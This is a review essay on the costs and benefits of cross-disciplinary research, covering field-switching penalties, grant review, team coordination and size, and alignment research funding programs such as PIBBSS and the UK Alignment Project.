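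The two fields also differ in method. Silva and Oduro found that 1.1% of safety papers included studies of people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. About 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. Silva and Oduro argue that the safety field's idea of catastrophe leaves those communities out. They acknowledge that part of the gap follows from their definitions, which put most work on social bias under ethics. But the definitions don't explain why so few safety papers include studies of people, which matters to funders who hope to bring psychologists or sociologists into safety research.

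Roytburg and Miller attribute the split more to institutions, such as separate conferences, departments and sources of money, than to ideas. They propose conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both sides. They also suggest shared tests that require a model to resist misuse and treat different groups fairly at the same time. Such a test could expose conflicts between these goals, for example if a filter that blocks dangerous requests also blocks harmless ones written in a minority dialect. Silva and Oduro list several papers that found this kind of harm from toxicity filters and alignment training, mostly to speakers of African American English. All of those papers presented it as an ethics problem.

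The Leverhulme center was an early attempt to bring the two sides together. It included Bostrom and Russell, known for their work on the long-term risks of AI, alongside people who studied AI's present effects. In 2019 two of its researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that the two sets of concerns overlapped and that the quarrel between the two sides was harmful. Nobody has checked whether the center's members wrote with the other side more often than similar researchers elsewhere did. Roytburg and Miller's method could test this with little effort.

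## What it costs researchers to work outside their field

DARPA had to push researchers to work across fields even when their contracts required it. Economists and sociologists of science have looked for the same reluctance in thousands of grant applications and millions of papers. They mostly find that researchers lose a good deal by leaving a familiar subject, even for a closely related one.

### The price of a change of topic

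NIH lets scientists propose their own topics for most of its grants, but it also publishes calls for work on topics it chooses, each with its own pot of money. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists toward less familiar work. If scientists apply to a call far from their usual work only when the pot is large, the extra money shows what it costs them to move that far.

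To measure distance, Myers compared the text of each call with the scientist's earlier papers. The method was the one that PubMed, the main database of medical papers, uses to suggest similar articles. It scores two texts as similar if they share topics, and rare topics count for more. The model then estimates the chance that scientist i applies to call j:

$$\text{chance of applying}_{ij} = F(s_{ij}) + G(p_j) + \delta\,\hat{n}_{ij} + \dots$$

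Here s is the similarity, p is the money available, and n̂ is the number of rivals the scientist expects. F and G turn similarity and money into a chance of applying, and the remaining terms cover other features of the call. The model includes rivals because a larger pot attracts more of them, which hides part of the money's effect on the decision to apply. In one version of the model, leaving rivals out cut the apparent effect of money by about 40%.

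Of 20 million pairs of scientists and funding calls, only about 5 in every 10,000 led to an application. In the same version of the model, one standard deviation more similarity between a scientist's work and the call raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, and one standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1. Most of the effect of similarity came from scientists whose work nearly matched the call. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

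In an early draft, Myers estimated that getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). One standard deviation is a small change. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is the difference between a dengue vaccine in monkeys, which is closer to that work than most next projects would be, and a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, which is about average.

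Myers's estimate comes from changes of topic within medicine, so it can't be extended to a psychologist who joins a machine learning project, which is a much larger move. The estimate may also be too high. NIH staff told Myers that they use funding calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds, and scientists may have avoided those areas for reasons other than distance from their own work.

The calls may still be good value. Awards under them were 8% to 22% larger than comparable open grants, depending on the comparison. This was far below a fourfold premium because most applicants were already close to the topic. Applicants to the calls and to the open competitions had similar records, with roughly 17 papers each as first or last author. Afterward, applicants to the calls published 10.3 such papers on average, compared with 9.0 for the others, whether or not they had won. Myers concluded that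 more productive scientists pursue these grants and that this may more than offset the extra cost. The early draft was more cautious, calling the costs and benefits of the two kinds of grant "quite similar".

Funding's effect on what people study may not last. In *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, a summary of the draft written for an advocacy group, Dinerstein (2019) reports that many researchers returned to their main interests once the award ended. This may explain why Sloan and CIFAR could do so much with modest sums. They mostly supported people who were already close to the subject, so they did not have to pay them to move far.

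### The pivot penalty

Myers measured what it takes to get scientists to move, and Ryan Hill and colleagues measured what happens to their work when they do. Their 2025 article in *Nature* covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. They worked out a pivot size for each paper by comparing the journals it cites with the journals its author had cited before:

$$\text{pivot size} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

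Here a_k is journal k's share of the author's past references, and b_k is its share of the new paper's references. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the lists have no journal in common.

Suppose an author's past and new references divide like this:

| | Journal A | Journal B | Journal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past references | 80% | 20% | 0% |
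| New paper | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Only journal A appears in both lists, so the top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Each square root is √(0.64 + 0.04) = √0.68, so the bottom, their product, is 0.68. The similarity is 0.16 / 0.68 = 0.235, and the pivot size is about 0.76.

Hill and colleagues then found that 7.4% of papers with the smallest pivots ranked in the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of papers with the largest pivots. They called this drop the pivot penalty. It appeared in nearly every field, at every career stage and in patents, and it grew over the decades.

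Part of the gap is a selection effect, because researchers who make large pivots may be less successful anyway. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher, the gap shrank but did not disappear. They also looked at events that pushed or pulled people into new areas, such as the retraction of a paper that researchers had relied on. The most striking case is COVID-19. Papers on the disease were heavily cited, but those by researchers whose earlier work was further from the topic did worse than the others.

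Published papers leave out projects that failed, so Hill and colleagues also followed preprints, which are drafts posted online before journal acceptance. Preprints with larger pivots were less likely to be published in a journal, so comparing only published papers would, if anything, understate the penalty.

One explanation is that established researchers who change fields lose the knowledge, reputation and contacts they built up in their old field. If that were the whole explanation, people who switch at the very start of a career should lose little. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, tested this on all 171,347 applications to the doctoral programs of a large US public university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of the applications, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the program.

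Those applicants had slightly lower grades, which again points to selection. With grades, test scores and other differences taken into account, the average switch lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%, about as much as a 0.06-point drop in grade point average on a four-point scale. The penalty looked about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone in the new field, though this result was statistically significant on only two of the three measures of distance.

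Once enrolled, students who had switched fields graduated at a rate about 11% lower than other students at any given time. They published as much and were cited as often, but they were no more likely to be among the top 20% in their year. These penalties are much milder than those Hill and colleagues found for working scientists. Xiang and colleagues can't say how the rejected applicants would have done, and all the data come from one university. Still, a small penalty at this stage is good news for fellowships that help people change fields early.

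### What citations leave out

Hill and colleagues relied mainly on citations, which depend on who reads a paper as well as on how good it is. A physicist who publishes in a biology journal has few contacts in that field to spread the word, and the physicist's usual readers may never see the paper. This is a real disadvantage for the physicist, but a funder who cares about the finding should give it less weight.

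The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of working papers, published one evaluation of an earlier draft. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the result but thought the draft should have explored the benefits of pivoting more. The evaluator also suggested other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals want to publish.

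In 2017 Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found that papers with highly novel combinations of sources took longer to gain recognition but were more likely to be among the most cited in the long run. A study that counts citations over a fixed number of years can therefore miss some of these papers' impact.

The evaluator also objected that the measure uses journals rather than fields. In the worked example, the pivot size is 0.76 whether journal C belongs to the same discipline as journal A or to a remote one. The Rao–Stirling index avoids this problem by weighting each pair of fields by the distance between them. Pivot size also counts teamwork as movement between fields. If a psychologist and a computer scientist write a paper together and each supplies half the references, the psychologist's share of familiar sources falls from 100% to 50%, which gives a pivot size of 0.29.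 The computer scientist gets the same score, though neither has worked outside their own expertise.

*Nature* argued in an editorial published with the study that science should encourage researchers to explore new fields, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. An essay in Undark (2025) counters that part of the penalty is defensible, because a cell biologist who wants to contribute to linguistics has to learn its history and methods first. This argument is partly convincing. If the penalty mostly reflects weak papers by people who know too little, rewarding pivots would produce more weak papers. Funders would do better to pay for the time researchers need to learn a new field.

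### Unusual combinations and outsiders

Other large studies seem to contradict Hill and colleagues, because they find that work that reaches across fields does unusually well. Uzzi (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million papers with three colleagues. They took every pair of journals in each paper's reference list and compared how often the pair occurred in science as a whole with how often it would occur if the citations were shuffled at random:

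$$z = \frac{\text{observed count} - \text{average count after shuffling}}{\text{standard deviation after shuffling}}$$

If two journals appear together 60 times, and the shuffled versions average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, then z is −4 and the pair is unusual. In the 1980 data, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z of 21.55 with *Experientia*, a common partner, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

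Each paper then has a range of z scores. The median measures how conventional the bulk of its references is, and the 10th percentile measures how unusual its strangest pairs are. Uzzi's team called a paper conventional if its median was in the upper half of all papers, and novel if its 10th percentile was below zero. They counted the 5% of papers with the most citations after eight years as hits.

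| Bulk of the references | Includes unusual pairs | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Yes | 9.11 |
| Conventional | No | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | Yes | 5.33 |
| Less conventional | No | 2.05 |

The best papers drew mostly on conventional sources and added a few surprising ones, a mix found in only 6.7% of papers. Papers that were novel without a conventional core did about as well as the average paper.

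This result is compatible with the pivot penalty because the two studies made different comparisons. Uzzi compared a paper's sources with those of other papers, and Hill and colleagues compared them with the author's own past sources. A chemist who writes a routine biology paper makes a large pivot without combining anything unusual, while a biologist who adds one idea from statistics to a familiar kind of paper makes a small pivot but may cite an unusual pair of sources. Hill and colleagues also found that papers with larger pivots drew less on established mixtures of sources, so they tend to lack the conventional core that successful papers have.

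Research that crosses disciplines is not always new. In Uzzi's data for the 1990s, only about 40% of journal pairs from different disciplines were unusual. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* gives the example of solid state physics, which overlaps with chemistry and engineering in materials science. Combining these fields is interdisciplinary but no longer novel.

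Papers that draw on more distant disciplines seem to have higher citation impact on average. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* covers 9.2 million interdisciplinary papers from 2000 to 2012. According to *International Research Collaboration* (2018), about 70% of the pairs of disciplines that these papers cited together were "win-win", meaning that papers citing both had higher citation impact. Earlier studies had disagreed, partly because of how they counted. Interdisciplinary physics programs in the Netherlands had a lower impact than other Dutch physics programs in raw citations, but the gap narrowed after adjusting for differences between fields.

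The findings about outsiders are harder to reconcile with the pivot penalty. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, used tens of millions of papers and patents to build a model that predicts which keywords and cited journals will occur together. Work with combinations that the model rated as unlikely was more likely to be in the top 10% by citations. An earlier version of the study, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019), compared three possible sources of surprise: varied careers, varied teams, and researchers publishing for an audience far from their own background. Most of the unpredictable successes came from scientists in one field who solved a problem in a distant one.

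Outsiders can produce many of the surprising successes and still fail more often than insiders. In an invented example, a surprising paper has a 12% chance of being a hit, whoever writes it. Other papers have a 6% chance if the author stays close to their own field and a 1% chance if the author has moved far from it.

| Authors | Papers | Surprising papers | Hits among surprising papers | Hits among the rest | Hit rate |
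|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to home | 9,000 | 90 | 11 | 535 | 6.1% |
| Far from home | 1,000 | 100 | 12 | 9 | 2.1% |

Outsiders write more than half of the surprising papers, and surprising papers are hits about twice as often as the others. But the typical paper by an outsider is routine and does badly. A study that starts from surprising successes will therefore find many outsiders but miss the penalty across all their papers.

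The penalty can also reverse when a field changes quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) follows scientists through the rise of deep learning and describes a "rigidity penalty". Most of them kept a moderate overlap with their earlier work, but the less overlap they kept, the higher their impact. They were moving within or near a field that was itself changing, where old expertise was losing value. This suggests that the usual penalty doesn't reliably apply in the years right after a breakthrough.

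### How review panels treat interdisciplinary proposals

In 2016 Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua examined all 18,476 proposals, funded and rejected, submitted to an Australian Research Council program over five years. Applicants had listed their project's fields and the share of the project in each. Bromham and colleagues gave higher scores to proposals that were spread more evenly across fields and whose fields were further apart. Proposals with higher scores were less likely to be funded, and this held across years, main fields and types of university.

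The study shows that interdisciplinary proposals are funded less often, but it can't show that panels are unfair to them. The proposals may be weaker, for the same reasons that papers with large pivots are. An experiment at a US medical school comes closer to separating bias from quality. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues had 142 reviewers each score 15 randomly assigned proposals. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Since different reviewers scored the same proposals, quality can't explain the second result, though experts may see more flaws. This fits the history of CIFAR's neural network program, which won approval through a physician with no stake in the field.

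In 2021 Ye Sun and colleagues analyzed 44,419 grants from the UK's research councils and compared researchers who had won interdisciplinary funding with similar specialists. The interdisciplinary researchers published papers with less impact in the short run but eventually won more grants and more money. Everyone in the data had won at least one grant, so the comparison leaves out people whose interdisciplinary proposals never succeeded.

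Funders can work around cautious panels. In a remark quoted by Myers, Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, said the institute used its calls for proposals partly for "innovation and high-risk science that may suffer in peer review". NIH convenes a separate panel for each call, so it can choose reviewers to suit the topic. The Good Science Project proposes large "field-shift" grants for established scientists who want to start again in a new area. It considers NIH's existing scheme, at about $40,000, far too small for people who often hold millions of dollars in grants, and Myers's estimates support that view.

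### Whether AI tools lower the cost

AI systems can help with the part of the difficulty that comes from missing knowledge. They can explain an unfamiliar literature, write code for an unfamiliar method and check a draft for beginner's mistakes. No study seems to have tested directly whether this help makes pivots more successful, and the papers that Hill and colleagues analyzed predate today's language models.

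The indirect evidence is mixed. In December 2025 Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* that researchers who used language models produced more papers and drew on a more varied literature, which should help people new to a subject. *Adapting to LLMs* (2025) reviews reasons to expect outsiders to adapt well to such technology, including their freedom from a discipline's conventions, but notes that they struggle for recognition.

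FQxI's *Risky Business*, however, describes a study of 41 million papers that James Evans and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who did not, and advanced faster in their careers. But AI use favored established fields over new ideas, probably because AI works best where there is plenty of data, which is where many people already work. Most of the papers in the study came from years when using AI meant training a model on a dataset, so the study offers little evidence about researchers who ask a chatbot to teach them statistics.

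Even an excellent AI tutor can't give a newcomer a circle of readers or a recommendation from someone a committee trusts, and the admissions data suggest that such a recommendation may matter a good deal. Easier access to knowledge might even make reviewers more suspicious of outsiders, if a fluent proposal no longer shows that its author understands the field.

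## Coordinating teams across disciplines and universities

Funders can spare researchers much of the effort of changing fields by paying specialists to work together while staying in their own fields. A psychologist on a mixed team doesn't have to become a machine learning researcher, but someone has to combine the two kinds of work. The time and effort this takes is the team's coordination cost. It can rise quickly with team size because any two members may need to talk. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of 5 has 10 pairs and a team of 15 has 105.

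Jonathon Cummings of Duke University and Sara Kiesler of Carnegie Mellon University produced much of the evidence on how research teams handle coordination. Their best-known finding is that teams had more trouble working across universities than across disciplines.

### Distance and discipline in US projects

In 1998 and 1999 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded grants under a program for cross-disciplinary research. Cummings and Kiesler studied 62 of the projects, relying on the researchers' own reports of how they had coordinated their work and what they had achieved, including new ideas, tools and the training of students.

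In *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2003) found that projects whose leaders came from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good results. Projects with leaders from more disciplines reported as many good results as those with leaders from fewer. Cummings and Kiesler concluded that the main problem was distance, and that bringing the researchers together in person only partly reduced the problem.

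The finding about disciplines is less certain than the one about universities. With only 62 projects, the study could easily have missed a moderate negative effect of mixing disciplines. NSF had also designed the program for mixed teams, so the study mostly compared mixed teams with even more mixed ones.

A later, larger study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), covered 491 NSF projects. Dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators stood out as predictors of success. Projects with more universities did less to coordinate and had fewer results. *Science Policy Research Report* (Cummings, 2018), a review of the field, reports that larger teams held fewer team meetings and transferred less knowledge.

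To test whether poor coordination explained the weaker results, Cummings and Kiesler used mediation analysis, which splits a relationship into two parts:

$$c = c' + a \times b$$

The change in results with each extra university has two parts: one explained by coordination and one left unexplained. The first part is the change in coordination activities with each extra university, multiplied by the change in results with each extra activity. Suppose each extra university goes with 0.5 fewer activities, and each activity goes with 0.4 more results. Coordination then accounts for a loss of 0.2 results per university. If the total loss is 0.25, coordination explains four-fifths of it. In the real data, insufficient coordination explained the negative relationship between the number of universities and results.

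These figures can't establish whether good coordination came before success or after it. A project that is going badly may stop holding meetings, and researchers who are pleased with a project may remember coordinating it well. According to Cummings, when proposals had similar ratings from reviewers, NSF panels also tended to fund the larger ones with more universities. If the panels were more lenient toward these proposals, some of the funded ones may have been weaker from the start and would have produced less even if distance did no harm. Cummings considers both studies weak evidence of cause and effect.

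A third study, *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues, 2013), tracked the publications and citations of 549 research groups from before their projects started until five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but each additional member added less if the group spanned more disciplines or institutions. This is stronger evidence because it includes a baseline and doesn't depend on the researchers' own reports. It fits with the earlier result if only small teams can absorb several disciplines fairly easily. The Human Brain Project's AI researchers, who split into small groups working in parallel, had both problems because they came from different disciplines and many institutions.

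The evidence that meetings help teams coordinate is mixed. Walsh and Maloney (2007) surveyed scientists in biology, mathematics, physics and sociology for *Collaboration structure, communication media, and problems in scientific work teams*. Larger and more distant teams had more coordination problems. Teams that used email more had fewer, while phone calls and face-to-face meetings made no significant difference. But teams in trouble may hold extra meetings to solve their problems, which would make meetings look less useful than they are.

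Having worked together before seems to help more. Cummings and Kiesler analyzed 3,911 pairs of collaborators in a 2008 paper, whose abstract appears in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*. Pairs who had worked together on an earlier project had stronger working ties, and both distance and differences of discipline hurt them less. People tend to keep working with partners they get along with, so some of this is a selection effect. Funders still have a reason to ask how people from different fields come to work together for the first time.

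### A randomized test of who meets whom

Kevin Boudreau, who led the experiment on grant reviewers, also ran one of the few randomized studies of how scientists find collaborators, published with colleagues in 2017. Harvard Medical School was offering grants for medical imaging research, and the team randomly assigned which interested researchers shared a room for 90-minute sessions, where they described their ideas and needs to one another.

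Pairs of researchers who shared a session were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together, an increase from 16 to 28 in every 10,000 pairs. Because the assignment was random, the sessions must have caused the difference. Everyone worked in the same university system and could have looked the others up at any time, which suggests that researchers miss many good partners because they never talk.

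This is the best causal support for paying people to meet, as Sloan and CIFAR did. It is weaker support for mixing disciplines. The effect was larger for pairs with the same specialty, probably because people from distant fields find it harder to see what they could contribute to each other's work.

A joint application is only the start of a collaboration. Jacqueline Lane and several of the same researchers later followed 15,817 pairs of scientists from a medical research symposium for six years. They had randomized which scientists had the chance to meet and used electronic badges to record who talked to whom. Pairs who talked went on to write more papers together if their interests partly overlapped. Pairs who talked and came from the same field cited each other less, which the researchers saw as a sign of competition. So it may be best to introduce people who work on the same problem in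 different fields.

### Applying and winning in Switzerland

The Swiss National Science Foundation's Sinergia program, which started in 2008, funds only joint proposals, usually from four or five researchers, and favors groups with complementary skills. Foray, Ayoubi and colleagues (2016) found in *The SINERGIA Program* that about 20% of applications involved only one discipline. The average team asked for 1.67 million Swiss francs.

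Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, in *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, studied 775 researchers in engineering, science and medicine who had applied between 2008 and 2012, some more than once, for a total of 1,060 cases. They matched each case with a scientist at a Swiss university who had not applied but had similar publications, citations, years of experience, other grants and so on. They compared the five years before the application with the five years after it.

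| | Papers | Yearly citations per paper | Had written with a co-applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 30.2 → 36.3 | 4.6 → 2.8 | 37% → 71% |
| Rejected applicants | 34.3 → 38.6 | 4.0 → 2.4 | 42% → 61% |
| Similar scientists who did not apply | 30.6 → 30.4 | 4.2 → 3.9 | – |

Winners and rejected applicants both published more after applying, while the matched scientists who had not applied did not. Ayoubi and colleagues estimate that applying led to 43% more papers, and conclude that writing a joint proposal is worthwhile even for those who lose. They suggest that applicants plan their research better, learn from one another and keep working together.

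The average applicant's output rose by only about 16%. The 43% figure comes from a regression on logarithms, which measures proportional changes, so a fall from 4 papers to 2 counts as much as a fall from 40 to 20. On that scale the applicants gained 0.18 and the matched scientists lost 0.25, so more than half of the reported effect is a decline among people who did not apply. Scientists who plan to retire, run a department or leave research have little reason to apply for a large joint grant, and matching on their past record can't account for such plans.

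To address selection, Ayoubi and colleagues repeated the analysis with an instrumental variable, which tries to isolate differences in who applied that are unrelated to how well people would have done anyway. The main results held. They accept that selection could still mean the true effect is smaller than estimated, but don't think it could reverse the effect, which seems fair.

Ayoubi and colleagues also conclude that applicants learned more, since they later cited an average of 99 journals they had not cited before, compared with 70 for the matched scientists. But people who write more papers cite more journals. Foray and colleagues had measured the share of journals that were new, using a different comparison group, and found almost no gap (71.0% for applicants and 69.4% for the others). Better evidence that applicants explored is that their new journals were further from their old ones.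 Their papers also lost about a third of their citations relative to the matched group. Ayoubi and colleagues think the applicants had moved into fields where few people knew them, which would fit the pivot penalty.

Winning made applicants about 17 percentage points more likely to write a paper with at least one of their co-applicants. It had no significant effect on how many papers they published, how often others cited them or how much they learned. These estimates are more convincing than those for applying, because everyone in the comparison had chosen to apply. The results were similar when Ayoubi and colleagues looked only at proposals with middling grades, where winners and losers were most alike.

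Grants averaging well over a million francs increased collaboration without noticeably increasing the number of papers applicants published. Foray and colleagues suggest that Swiss professors can carry on without the grant because they have enough basic funding and enough other places to apply. A funder that wanted collaboration would still count this as a success, though neither evaluation checked whether the papers contained joint results.

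Ayoubi and colleagues conclude that encouraging more people to apply could be as efficient as spending more on projects. This may not work for long, because more applications could lower the success rate from about 45%, and researchers might put much less effort into proposals, or skip them, if the odds were poor. Sinergia also asks for little paperwork, so most of the work of applying is research planning that applicants can use even if they aren't funded.

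### Team size and disruption

Funders also have to decide how large a team to support. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 and found that small teams' work tended to open new directions, while large teams' work tended to extend existing ones.

To measure this, Wu and colleagues looked at what later works cite:

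$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

Here n_i is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both, and n_k is the number that cite only the references. D runs from −1, when all of these works cite both and the paper has developed its sources, to 1, when all of them cite the paper without its references and it has replaced them.

Two famous physics papers show the difference. In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed a theory of how systems such as sandpiles reach a critical state on their own. Their paper scores 0.86, because later researchers treated it as a starting point. In 1995 seven physicists at MIT reported that they had made a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists predicted 70 years earlier. Their paper scores −0.58, because papers that cite it usually cite earlier work too. The MIT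 experiment won a share of a Nobel Prize, so a low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant.

Disruption fell steadily as teams grew, and the same people did less disruptive work when they were in larger teams. This makes it less likely that small teams simply attract more original people, but people may still choose small teams for their more original projects. In The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?*, the sociologist John Walsh, who led the survey on coordination problems, notes that the effect appears even as teams grow from one person to ten. He argues that small teams can take more chances because less money and fewer careers are at stake. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans advises funders to act like venture capitalists and back many small, mostly unconnected efforts.

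Later critics have found serious problems with the measure. For one, it depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose that 50 later works cite only the paper, 20 cite both the paper and its references, and 30 cite only its references, so D = (50 − 20)/100 = 0.30. If the paper had cited more works, some of the 50 would probably have cited one of those too, and more later works would have cited only its references. If the counts became 40, 30 and 90, D would drop to 10/160, or about 0.06, although the paper's ideas would be the same. Reference lists have grown longer over the decades, which pushes scores down.

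Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli reanalyzed the data with this in mind and found that the link between team size and disruption was very small, and became positive above about eight authors. Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out another flaw in 2024. If a database lists no references for a paper, n_j and n_k are both zero, and the paper gets the highest possible disruption score. They argued that such records explained much of an apparent decline in disruption across science.

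The case for small teams is therefore weaker than it looked in 2019, and it always rested on a correlation. It is also weak evidence about mixing disciplines, since a small team can include both a psychologist and a computer scientist. Cummings's review describes a separate study by You-Na Lee, Walsh and Jian Wang, in which teams with expertise in more fields combined more unusual sources but were no more likely to write one of the most cited 1% of papers.

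### The state of the evidence

Cummings's review also notes that studies of a few dozen or a few hundred projects find that larger teams coordinate worse, while studies of millions of papers find that larger teams publish more and are cited more. The findings differ partly because databases of papers leave out teams that failed, for example because they didn't win a grant or never finished a paper. Author lists can also mislead, because a paper with five names could come from a project that nine people worked on at various times.

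Cummings found no randomized study of how a science team's size affects its work. The review instead considers a funder with $1.5 million left, who could support one team of 15 or three teams of five. In Cummings's judgment, the large team will probably publish more if its members can work fairly independently, but the three small teams probably will if members have to combine knowledge from several disciplines or universities, because small teams need much less coordination. This advice is sensible, but it extrapolates from correlations.

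In 2025, the National Academies reached a similar view in a report on team science, calling the research on science teams "not yet well developed". They recommend that teams agree on a written charter, build a shared vocabulary, manage the project systematically and regularly discuss what went well and badly. The evidence for these practices comes mainly from case studies and from research on other kinds of teams. The report warns that science teams may differ too much from those teams for all of that research to apply.

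Some of the reasons for the gap are practical. The National Academies note that funders pay for science teams but seldom for research on them, and that scientists are often too busy to take part in that research or doubt the value of surveys. Training in teamwork ranges from one-hour sessions to semester-long courses. Some organizers judge the training by whether participants later win grants, and others don't evaluate it at all.

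Most of the findings on distance also come from before video calls became routine, and the National Academies say it is still unclear whether newer tools make science teams more effective. The closest evidence they cite is a study of an Indian technology firm, in which Michael Gibbs and colleagues tracked the ideas that more than 48,000 employees submitted before, during and after the pandemic. When people worked from home, they submitted as many ideas as before, but the quality fell. When they moved to a mix of home and office, the number of ideas fell too. Gibbs and colleagues suspect that people had fewer unplanned conversations, which would fit the Harvard experiment. But the whole firm changed its working habits during a pandemic, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

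In 2015 the National Academies recommended that funders require teams to submit a collaboration plan and explain how they would integrate their disciplines. Many NSF calls for large research centers now expect applicants to describe each member's role and how the parts of the project depend on one another. Cummings proposed a cheap way to test whether such requirements help. A funder with several review panels could randomly choose which panels assess team size and integration plans, then compare how the funded teams perform.

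## What cross-disciplinary funding has produced in alignment research

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute spent most of it on a grant competition open to lawyers and economists as well as computer scientists. Later programs with much more money have also invited outsiders into alignment research, but several are too new to have many results.

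### The 2015 grants

Almost 300 teams applied. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over three years. Another $1.5 million was for a research center that Oxford and Cambridge would run, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Open Philanthropy, a US foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, provided part of the $7 million and reviewed the results a year and a half into the projects.

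By then the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organized or joined 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy's staff thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others were good enough that the foundation might have funded them directly. They were less enthusiastic about the six projects on policy and strategy, some of which would probably have happened anyway. Eight more grants went to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, who might well have done similar work without the money.

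Many of the projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than the staff expected one graduate student to cost. The staff had grown more worried about proposals that mentioned AI safety but continued work the researchers had already planned. Myers's research on medical grants suggests that small grants usually fund such work, because it takes a great deal of money to move established scientists to a new topic.

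Open Philanthropy also tried to work out what its own $1,186,000 had changed. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cutoff before the foundation offered its money, and six of those eight had gone fairly well after a year. These projects were not obviously worse than the rest, though the sample is small and nobody followed the teams that weren't funded. The review has other weaknesses. It relies on the opinions of Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition, and the institute's staff read the text before publication. It also names almost no projects, so readers can't check whether any produced a joint result.

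### Later programs

The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with $15 million from a private philanthropic fund. It supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, work that involves game theorists and social scientists.

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) ran its first summer fellowship in 2022. It selects mostly doctoral students and postdocs from fields such as evolutionary biology, neuroscience and philosophy, and pairs each with an alignment researcher for about three months. This design makes sense if the evidence from doctoral admissions is right that people who change fields early lose little, and lose less when someone in the new field vouches for them.

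One of the clearest joint results in alignment came partly through PIBBSS. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, used computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies what an ideal predictor of a sequence must keep track of. If a hidden process with three states produces a string of letters, the ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state, and those three probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For the process they chose, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In 2024 Shai, Riechers and colleagues trained a small language model only to guess the next letter, and found the same fractal in its internal signals. Without the physics, machine learning researchers had no reason to look for that shape. A small grant program called Lightspeed Grants paid for the start of the work, and Shai continued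 it as a PIBBSS affiliate. Because this example is remembered for its success, it doesn't show what the typical PIBBSS fellow achieved.

The largest open competition is the Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The total is £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. CIFAR is also a backer. The institute's staff helped shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets before outside experts reviewed them, so even the teams that weren't funded may have benefited, as in the Swiss Sinergia program.

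In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will study how rules and incentives could shape the behavior of AI systems, and what changes when a designer can make an agent forget. A Stanford project tests a way of training neural networks that makes the outcome easier to predict.

The UK government promised a second round when it announced the awards in February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The awards are less than a year old, so there is nothing to evaluate yet. The 41 shortlisted teams that did not receive awards would make a reasonable comparison group if someone tracked them.

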